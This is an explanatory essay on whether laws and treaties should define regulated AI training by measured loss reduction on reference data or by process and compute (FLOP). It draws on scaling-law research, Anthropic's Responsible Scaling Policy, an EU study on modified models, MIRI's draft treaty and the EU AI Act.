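# Defining regulated AI training by cumulative loss reduction on reference data

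## What loss measures and what a definition of training has to do

A law or treaty that limits AI training has to define training so that developers, regulators and courts can tell which computing work it covers. One candidate test is cumulative loss reduction. Loss measures how badly a model predicts given data, and most training consists of reducing it. An examiner would measure a model's loss on a fixed body of text, the reference data, and add up how far it falls over all the changes the developer makes to the model. Work that reduced loss by more than a set total would count as regulated training, meaning training that the law limits, licenses or requires developers to report.

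The main rival test is based on the training process. It counts changes to the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the computation used for those changes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to "your" and "that". To generate text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the input and repeats. To measure loss, an examiner feeds in existing text instead of generating any, always with the true preceding words, and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually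 came next.

The usual loss for language models, cross-entropy, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(token)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text and p(token) is the probability the model assigned to the token that occurred. The sum does not include probabilities for tokens that did not occur. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11. The loss is their average, 1.03 nats per token, and most of it comes from the token with probability 0.1. An update that raised that probability to 0.2 would reduce the loss by 0.23, while one that raised the 0.9 to 1 would reduce it by less than 0.04.

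A natural starting point for the scale is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and guesses uniformly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it assigns each token a probability of 1/100,000, so its loss is ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats per token, on any text. A network with random weights starts at roughly this loss. A model can score worse by assigning very low probabilities to tokens that do occur, but any useful model has to beat a uniform guess.

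### Perplexity and bits per byte

Researchers often report loss as perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, e^L. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices open at each token. The three-token example has a perplexity of 2.8, a uniform guess over 100,000 tokens has a perplexity of 100,000, and perfect prediction has a perplexity of 1. Small differences in loss can look larger as perplexity. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) reported a perplexity of 7.16 for the model Chinchilla on WikiText-103, a standard test text, against 7.75 for an earlier model, Gopher, which is a difference of about 0.08 nats in loss.

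Loss per token and perplexity both depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Jurafsky and Martin warn that this makes it hard to compare models with very different tokenizers. For example, if another tokenizer treated the three-token text above as a single token, and the model gave it the same overall probability, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045, the loss would be 3.10 nats per token instead of 1.03. The model would still predict the text exactly as well as before.

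Dividing by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which a computer stores it, removes the problem. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × L / ln 2

If the three tokens take up 12 bytes, the example comes to 0.37 bits per byte under either tokenizer. A legal limit written in nats per token would let a developer change the score by switching tokenizers, without making the model better or worse, so a rule that compares different models needs bits per byte or an equivalent measure.

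### The loss that no model can remove

Even the best possible model has some loss, because text is not fully predictable. If a document records the toss of a fair coin, the best forecast assigns heads and tails a probability of one half each and still has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that word. The average of this remaining loss over a body of text is called irreducible loss. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines it as the entropy of the process that generated the data, a lower bound that no model attains.

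Researchers cannot measure the floor directly, so they train many models, fit a scaling law (a formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data and compute) and take the constant that remains when size and data grow without limit. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models, found a constant of 1.69 nats per token, which "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart, fitted the same formula again and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. They traced the mismatch to an optimisation routine that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and to the rounding of published values. The correction is small compared with a starting loss of 11.5, but it matters near the floor. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data,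 the original formula implies that about 0.23 nats of removable loss remain, and the refitted one about 0.16.

More recent estimates suggest that the best open models are close to the floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to a working value for the floor of 0.593 bits per byte, when a model sees 512 bytes of context. The best of those models, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached 0.682. If the working value is right, about 93 per cent of Kimi's loss is irreducible.

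Whether the estimated loss floor is right depends partly on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares the formula behind the Chinchilla estimates with another, called Farseer, which permits a floor at or near zero. The argument for a zero floor is that a long enough stretch of preceding text is usually unique in the data, so only one continuation ever follows it. That holds for a finite collection of documents but is weaker for new text, where a passage with only one recorded continuation could still have gone on in many ways. Because the estimated floor varies with the method, a rule would do better to count the fall from a measured starting loss than the share of removable loss that a developer has eliminated.

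### Training loss and held-out loss

A loss figure also depends on whether the model was trained on the text. Training loss, the loss on the data developers fit the model to, can fall because the model has memorised passages, so researchers judge models by their loss on held-out data, which they keep out of training. *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?* (2020) describes perplexity on a held-out set as an attempt to capture how well a model has learned the distribution behind the text, and not just the sample. *Byte Language Models* uses a held-out set of 18,523 documents drawn from web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit, computer code and Wikipedia.

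Held-out data is hard to keep out of a training set because copies of the same text appear across the web. Hoffmann and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into Chinchilla's lead over Gopher on language-modelling tests, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and test text leaking into its training set might have inflated its results. They put more weight on other tasks. In a legal setting, the developer would also have a motive to let the reference data leak or to keep it out, depending on how the rule treats the result.

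### How developers train a language model

Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, draw the basic distinction: training determines the values of the weights, and inference runs the program with those weights. Most training proceeds by gradient descent. The software computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out how a small change in each weight would alter that loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

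new weight = old weight − α × ∂L/∂w

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Training a large model takes a great many steps, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model, the loss at this stage is the next-token cross-entropy described above, averaged over each batch. A loss-based definition fits pre-training most naturally, because developers are already minimising nearly the same quantity that an examiner would measure. Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet adapted to answering questions or following instructions.

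Fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing weights on a narrower set of data. A company might train a general model further on legal or medical text, or on instructions paired with good responses, which is how developers turn a base model into one that follows requests. The loss is usually still cross-entropy, but on the new text. Loss on separate reference data can fall, stay flat or rise while the model improves at its new task. A variant called distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites DeepSeek-V3, which its developer fine-tuned on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for a reported cost of about $10,000, excluding pre-training.

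In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This does not train the model to match a fixed text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which of several answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code works. Developers may use reinforcement learning to improve a model considerably without aiming to lower its loss on any reference text.

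Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvements to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training. It also notes that the stages of development overlap in practice and that developers continue to fine-tune models after release.

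### What a legal definition has to do

Legal scholars have worked more on defining AI than on defining training, but their requirements for a definition also apply to training. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, tests existing definitions of AI for over-inclusiveness, under-inclusiveness, precision, practicability and flexibility. He finds that they are highly over-inclusive and vague, and that some leave out things they should cover. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that each element of a definition should correspond to a feature that people can observe or document, so that authorities can apply the definition without deep technical expertise.

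A definition of training must distinguish training from running a finished model, cover new methods, exclude harmless work, and be verifiable by a party that does not trust the developer.

Training sets a model's weights and use runs them, but the two are not always easy to separate. They can share the same chips, and Sze and colleagues point out that the computation which traces the loss back to each weight is very similar in form to inference. A model's predictions can also improve without training in the ordinary sense. When a user puts worked examples into a prompt, the loss on the text that follows may drop, but Jurafsky and Martin stress that the weights do not change. A definition based on loss alone would have to specify what the examiner puts before the reference text, or a well-chosen prompt would count as training. A definition based on changes to weights would exclude prompting,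 but it would have to specify how to treat a deployed model that its developer keeps updating, since that model is being used and trained at the same time.

Any list of training methods can become outdated as new ones appear. A statute that named only pre-training on text would miss reinforcement learning, and one that set its limit by the cost of a typical large run would miss a cheap distillation from a stronger model. A test of results is attractive because it need not name the method, but only as long as new methods affect the result it measures.

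Sparing harmless work calls for narrower wording, since broad wording covers more of it. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on radiological images changes weights, and so does a student who trains a toy model on a laptop. The loss of the student's model may also fall several nats from 11.5, far more than the difference between one leading model and the next. Neither a change in weights nor a fall in loss is therefore enough by itself to identify dangerous work, so both definitions need thresholds or exemptions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* recommends drawing the boundary where risk-based obligations begin to apply, with explicit exemptions to prevent disputes over borderline cases.

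Requiring an independent check goes further than most statutes do. An ordinary regulator can often start from the developer's own records and punish false ones. A rival state under a treaty has less reason to accept those records and less power to punish anyone, and a developer close to a limit has reason to distort them. A loss figure is only as reliable as the evidence that it came from the real model, on the agreed text, at the right point in training. A compute figure likewise depends on knowing which chips ran, for how long, and what they computed.

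## The case for defining training by measured loss reduction

The case for a loss-based definition starts from governments' reason for limiting training, which is concern about what a finished model can do. Chips, electricity and changes to weights matter only as means of producing such a model, and a developer can vary them. If an examiner can measure the model itself, the legal definition should depend on that measurement rather than on how the model was produced.

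No law or treaty defines training by loss reduction, and nobody appears to have proposed such a definition in a policy paper or forum post. The case for such a definition therefore has to draw on related work, mainly a company's safety policy, a study for the European Commission and the research on scaling laws.

### What an outcome test would count

A loss-based definition of training covers any method that lowers loss on the reference data. Suppose four developers each bring a model from 2.0 to 1.9 nats per token on that data. One runs more gradient descent on web text, another distils a stronger model, a third merges the weights of two existing models, and the last uses an unpublished technique. A statute that defines training by its methods would have to describe all four, and its drafters cannot describe the last. Under the loss test, the examiner records a reduction of 0.1 nats per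 token in every case. However, methods such as reinforcement learning can improve a model without lowering this loss, and the test would miss those improvements.

A test based on measured loss reduction would not count computation that fails to improve a model's predictions. Large projects devote a lot of computation to runs whose loss stops falling early or climbs back up. Some operations also change every weight without improving prediction. Quantisation, for example, stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, and usually makes the loss slightly worse. One objection is that developers still learn from failed runs which methods work. A defender of the test can answer that this knowledge lowers the loss of the next model, and that the examiner counts it there.

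The test also counts gains from better algorithms, which a FLOP count leaves out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a voluntary safety framework from the developer of the Claude models, roughly estimates their effect. Between 2018 and early 2024, compute in the largest training runs grew about 4.2-fold a year. More efficient algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year, and improvements after training another factor of 3, though Anthropic called that last figure informal. Together they multiply to about 35-fold growth a year. A regulator who counted only FLOP would have measured the 4.2-fold growth in compute, which is two-fifths of the total on a logarithmic scale. One who tracked loss would have measured roughly the first two factors, or 12-fold growth. Both would have missed much of the third, because it includes better prompting and software that lets a model work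 through a task in steps, neither of which changes the weights.

Finally, loss is a continuous number, so a law could set several tiers of duties along it, and a developer could see a limit approaching. Tests of dangerous abilities give much less clear results. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its policy, reported that capability levels fixed in advance had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. By contrast, an examiner with the weights and an agreed text can compute a loss in one pass. This would be an improvement only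 if loss tracks danger, which is a separate question.

### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

The nearest precedent is version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023. It tied the timing of the company's safety tests to "effective compute", roughly the compute a model would have taken to train without improvements in technique (Anthropic, 2023). The company planned to track effective compute by measuring how its models' capabilities grew, and gave "cross-entropy loss on a test set" as an example of one such measure.

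If loss were the measure, a developer would keep an older training method as a baseline and record how its loss falls as compute grows. The developer would then measure the new model's loss and use that record to find how much compute the baseline method would have needed to reach the same loss. That amount is the new model's effective compute. If it is four times the effective compute of the last model tested, the actual compute may only have doubled, with a better algorithm accounting for the rest of the increase.

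Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including mid-run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the warning signs about sixfold below the level of effective compute that worried it. A model just short of a warning sign could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level by a factor of 1.5. If a test showed a warning sign and the safeguards for the next safety level were not ready, the company would pause training.

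This is only a partial precedent for a legal definition. Anthropic named loss as one example of a capability measure and did not commit to using it. It applied the measure to its own models, and nobody outside the company checked the figure. More importantly, Anthropic used the fourfold rise only to decide when to run other tests, and those tests determined whether training could continue. Some inaccuracy is acceptable in that kind of trigger because the buffer allows for error. A law that used loss to determine which work counts as training would have no second test unless its drafters added one.

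At least one large improvement also failed to set off the trigger. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it reported that the model solved 64 per cent of the problems in an internal coding evaluation, compared with 38 per cent for the earlier Claude 3 Opus. It also stated that the new model had not reached the fourfold threshold for a full evaluation. The company appears not to have published the calculation. The coding gain may have come mostly from post-training, or the measure may have lagged behind it.

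### From a number to a judgement

Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold figure but no longer mentioned loss. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pre-trained model's performance on relevant tasks equal to what K times the baseline's compute would bring. It planned to track this during pre-training on a weighted mixture of datasets chosen for the risks in question, such as coding and science. This could still have meant measuring loss on coding and science text, but the company called the method an open research question and reserved the right to replace the metric.

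Anthropic lengthened the second trigger, for improvements after pre-training, from three months to six. It explained that it measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them. The policy therefore relied on elapsed time to account for progress that effective compute missed.

The same version contained a rule closer to a legal limit, because reaching a measured level was enough to stop training without a further test. If a model required the stricter security standard, called ASL-3, and that standard was not yet in place, Anthropic would not train another model of comparable or greater capability, defined as 1x or more in effective compute. Staff would monitor each pre-training run against the earlier model and pause the run if it reached that level.

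Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in 2024. In a review of the policy's first year, on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It could not confidently predict how much further scaling would bring a model to a dangerous level, so staff had relied on observation and rough estimates. A more accurate loss figure would not have solved this problem, because the difficulty was in connecting effective compute to dangerous abilities.

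Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, did not change the fourfold trigger or its definition. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 had a separate threshold for AI that could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the yearly growth that the company had put at 35-fold.

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, mentions the fourfold trigger only in its record of past changes. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis whenever it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed. For models in internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days of finding that certain risks significantly exceed those of earlier models. The policy gives no formula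 for "significantly" in either case.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research still uses something like effective compute. The company would consider the threshold met if, among other conditions, AI plausibly doubled the rate of progress in overall capabilities. In a footnote's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, which makes the "effective scaleup" ninefold. A year at double that rate would produce a scaleup of about 81-fold. Anthropic adds that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

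Anthropic's published reasons for the rewrite were that capability tests were ambiguous, government action was slow, and no company could achieve some safeguards alone. Anthropic did not cite effective compute, so the change is not evidence that the measure failed. But it shows that a developer came to prefer judgement to a numerical measure, even though it had full access to its own models and did not need to convince a rival of the figures.

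### Measuring changed behaviour for the EU

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, so the authorities may face the related question of whether a modified model is a new one. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) approached this question through changes in the model's behaviour. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published their work as an external study that does not represent the Commission's position.

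Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare capability profiles. An examiner tests the model before and after modification, estimates a level for each of four cognitive capabilities, and adds up the absolute differences. If the levels go from 3, 4, 2 and 5 to 4, 4, 2 and 3, the distance is 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 3. They chose this sum because, when successive modifications push each capability in a consistent direction, the distances of the steps add up to the distance between the first model and the last. Unlike loss reduction, their measure counts the fall from 5 to 3 as much as a rise of the same size, because they wanted to know whether the model was different, while a limit on training depends on whether it is better.

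Their alternative compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions, using a statistic called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To get the observed agreement, the examiner multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds these products for each question and averages the sums over all questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A score of 1 requires both models to be certain of the same answers, so a model can score zero against an exact copy of itself. For example, if a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 on every question with two options, its observed and expected agreement with the copy are both 0.82, and the score is zero. A regulator would therefore have to set any cut-off relative to the original model's score against itself.

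Both approaches require extensive testing, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered proxies that are easier to measure, including a modification's cost, its compute and the amount of data it uses. They concluded that only experiments could show whether these proxies predict a change in behaviour. To test a proxy for quantisation, for example, researchers would store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits, measure how much each model's profile changed, and set a limit on the proxy only if it predicted the change well. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no numerical threshold, which they regarded as a policy choice, and did not propose loss as the measure.

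The study supports part of the case for a loss test, since it treats results as a workable basis for a legal line and process figures as proxies that need validating. It also raises a difficulty for any outcome test, because developers need to know before a run starts whether the law will cover it. Pacchiardi and colleagues were sceptical that anyone would soon be able to calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour. However, developers can forecast pre-training loss fairly well, which is unusual among outcomes.

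### Predicting loss from compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of model size, of the amount of data and of compute, so long as the other factors do not hold it back. For compute spent in the best proportions, the relation was roughly

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Quadrupling the compute multiplies the loss by 4^(−0.05), or 0.93, a reduction of 7 per cent. Ten times the compute reduces it by 11 per cent. The formula has no minimum loss above zero, so the predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows. Anthropic linked to this paper in the 2023 policy.

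Hoffmann and colleagues, the Chinchilla team, added a floor in 2022 and separated the effects of size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second and third terms are the additional loss due to the model's finite size and the finite amount of training data, respectively. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

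The two teams also disagreed about how to use additional compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into a bigger model, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, which used roughly the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion. By the 2022 formula, Chinchilla's loss should be about 0.06 nats lower than Gopher's. A loss test would count this improvement, but a FLOP count would not, because it came from a better method with hardly any extra compute.

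Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024. They raised the floor to 1.82 and changed the data term most, with A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Because the two exponents are nearly equal, their version agrees better with the advice to grow parameters and data together. It also changes how much compute corresponds to a given fall in loss.

### What a fall in loss is worth in compute

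For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the 2022 constants give

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats per token

Less heavily rounded constants bring this to 1.92. A common approximation puts training compute at 6 × N × D, here about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Doubling both parameters and tokens therefore quadruples the compute. It shrinks the size term to 0.066 and the data term to 0.134, for a loss of 1.89, a fall of about 0.05. With ten times the compute, parameters and tokens each grow 3.2-fold and the loss falls by about 0.07. The refit puts the starting loss at 1.97 and makes every fall smaller:

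| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Fall in loss, 2022 constants (nats) | Fall in loss, 2024 refit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| 6 times | 0.058 | 0.043 |
| 10 times | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| 100 times | 0.123 | 0.088 |

These numbers are small compared with the roughly 9.6-nat gap between the loss of a uniform guess over 100,000 tokens and Chinchilla's loss. To apply Anthropic's original scheme at this scale, an examiner would have to distinguish a fourfold rise from the sixfold buffer, a difference of about 0.01 nats on either set of constants. Loss is continuous, but near the frontier a regulator would be working with differences in the second and third decimal places.

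The choice of constants also matters more than the modest correction to the floor suggests. Suppose a treaty allowed developers to go no more than 0.05 nats below Chinchilla's loss. The 2022 constants imply that they could use about 4.5 times Chinchilla's compute, while the refit implies nearly nine times. An examiner would enforce the same limit either way, but negotiators who relied on the 2022 constants would have allowed almost twice the growth in compute they intended.

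A limit set as a fixed number of nats also affects small and large models very unevenly. By the 2022 formula, quadrupling the compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 8 billion tokens lowers its loss by about 0.22 nats, nearly five times the fall at Chinchilla's scale. A rule that required a license for every reduction of 0.05 nats would therefore cover modest increases in compute for small models but miss much larger increases for the largest ones. A drafter could apply the rule only below a certain loss, or could write the limit in effective compute, as Anthropic did. The second option would set the same threshold, such as a fourfold increase, at every scale.

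Effective compute has its own drawback, because the law would need an official curve for converting loss to compute. The constants above reflect one team's data, tokenizer and training methods in 2022 and would not carry over to a different reference text. A regulator would have to choose a baseline method, use it to train a series of increasingly large models, measure each model's loss on the reference data and fit a curve. Developers could then use the curve to look up the likely figure for a planned run. But a regulator is unlikely to train baseline models as large as those at the frontier, so it would have to extrapolate the curve at the top of the range, where the limit matters most.

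Neither version of the rule captures every change a regulator might care about. For example, a model with a third of Chinchilla's parameters and nine times its training tokens takes three times the compute to train. On the refitted constants, its loss is 1.970 nats, practically the same as Chinchilla's 1.974. The 2022 constants give a larger fall of 0.04. Developers make this trade because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If the refit is right, the extra compute barely improves prediction, so it would count for almost nothing under a loss test. But the developer could run about three times as many copies on the same chips. Whether the law should count that depends on whether it is meant to limit how good a single model becomes or how much capable AI a developer can put to work.

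## The case for defining training by process and compute

Supporters of a process-based definition agree that the danger lies in what a finished model can do. But they argue that a government that wants to prevent a dangerous model has to act before there is a model to measure, so it has to regulate the work that would produce one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has written this position into a draft treaty. The European Union already uses compute in a law that is in force, although that law attaches duties to large models and does not limit training.

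### MIRI's definition and thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient descent or any other search or learning method. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play, and large searches over training settings that also update the weights. Because these are only examples, the definition would cover a new way of optimising weights without an amendment.

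The definition does not depend on whether the run succeeds. A run whose loss stops falling early still counts as training, and so does reinforcement learning that improves a model's answers but leaves its loss on ordinary text unchanged. Merging two existing models is harder to classify, because averaging their weights changes the parameters but arguably involves no search or learning. Averaging also takes so little computation that a FLOP limit would not cover it either way.

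Because the definition covers runs of every size, the drafters rely on thresholds to exempt harmless work:

| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Post-training here includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models' weights are public, so the coalition could not stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications.

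The limits are low by the industry's standards. Training Chinchilla, a model from 2022, took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and would have needed approval. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been illegal. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the upper limit would cost around a million dollars.

MIRI set the lower limit high enough that hobbyists would not break it by accident. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week at full theoretical speed to complete a training run of 10²² FLOP, and 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take five years.

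A developer planning a run between the two limits would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only techniques on an approved list. Under *Article IV* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, the run could go ahead if the authority did not respond within 30 days. In both versions, the authority could examine checkpoints during the run and pause it if the model showed worrying capabilities. MIRI's scheme therefore uses results, but only to stop runs that the FLOP limits would have allowed.

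Chips can calculate at different levels of numerical precision, so the drafters count FLOP as either the total number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10²³ operations at 32 bits counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is illegal. A developer could not halve the count by switching to 8 bits, because the total number of operations would then be the higher figure.

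One gap is that the limits apply to each run separately, and neither the definition nor the article on thresholds has a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer might argue that three post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP are each legal, although together they total 2.7 times the limit. Inspectors could still refuse to approve the later runs, since each is large enough to need approval.

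### The timing objection to outcome tests

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but it chose to limit FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. If a model is already dangerous by the time anyone can test it, its developer may be unable to contain it, and governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. A developer can calculate FLOP before a run begins, so the developer is unlikely to exceed a FLOP limit by accident.

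The objection is weaker against a loss test than against tests of dangerous abilities, because pre-training loss is fairly predictable and an examiner can measure it on checkpoints throughout a run. A law could require a developer to stop once loss reached a limit, just as Anthropic's 2024 policy in some cases required stopping at a limit on effective compute. But the developer would then start an expensive run based on a forecast, and MIRI points out that scaling laws hold only for fixed algorithms and data quality. With a new algorithm, loss could fall past the limit between two checkpoints.

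MIRI also objects that cross-entropy loss is "itself meaningless" until someone connects it to what a model can do in practice. FLOP has the same problem. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and it describes its upper limit as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. A cautious loss limit could be justified the same way. FLOP's advantage is that a developer controls it and knows it in advance, since its relation to danger is no better understood than that of loss.

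Scher and colleagues cite arms-control treaties as precedents for numerical limits. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships. These precedents support using a number, but they do not favour a process measure over an outcome measure, since both treaties limited outcomes, namely the size of the explosion and of the finished ship.

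### The European Union's compute rules

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The law presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, if its cumulative training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

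The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider can argue that a model above the threshold lacks these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The EU uses compute to create a presumption that evidence about the model can overturn, whereas MIRI's draft uses compute to determine what is legal, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology.

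The European Commission uses a lower figure to help decide which models are general-purpose. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative criterion of 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. The Commission considered it infeasible to list the capabilities such a model must have. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission called it "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach at present, and left open the use of benchmarks later. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it.

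The EU also uses compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, the legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP.

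Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* reports that a modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. The test does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that any further training by that provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

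The one-third threshold is high. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of R1's compute on post-training to improve its reasoning, a quarter of what it used for pre-training. Another company doing the same work on DeepSeek's base model would have stayed below the threshold. This suggests that a modest share of compute can change a model's behaviour substantially, which supports the caution of Pacchiardi and colleagues about untested proxies.

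### Why Erben and colleagues prefer compute

Erben and colleagues wrote for the same Joint Research Centre collection as Pacchiardi and colleagues, and their study does not represent the Commission's position either. They prefer compute because it correlates with capability and developers can estimate it before training. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without learning a developer's methods. Compute also rises with cost, so the duties fall on the developers with the most resources.

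Part of their evidence that compute correlates with capability depends on loss. They cite data from the research group Epoch AI on 231 language models, in which larger training runs have lower loss. Compute also correlates weakly with average scores across many tasks, but it does not reliably predict the score on any one of them. To the extent that the case for compute rests on scaling laws, it assumes that lower loss goes with greater capability, as a loss test does, and also that more compute goes with lower loss.

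One definition of cumulative compute covers all computation that contributes directly to updating the final model's weights. In doubtful cases, it includes computation that creates training inputs specific to the model's current state. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on that move. Counting only the weight updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computation.

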